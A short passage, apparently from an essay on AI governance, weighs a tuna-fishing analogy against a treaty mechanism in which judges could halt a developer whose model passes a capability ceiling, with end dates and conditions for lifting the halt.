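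The tuna case is only a partial guide here. Every tonne that Japan left in the sea helped the stock a little, even while Indonesian and Taiwanese boats kept fishing. But if the danger comes from the first model to pass a certain level, stopping B's developer may only change who gets there first. A halt of a few weeks would still be useful if it gave evaluators time to work out whether the danger was real, but a halt of years would be hard to justify. The judges could therefore set an end date that A must apply to extend, and let B ask for the halt to be lifted if a developer outside the treaty passes the same ceiling.
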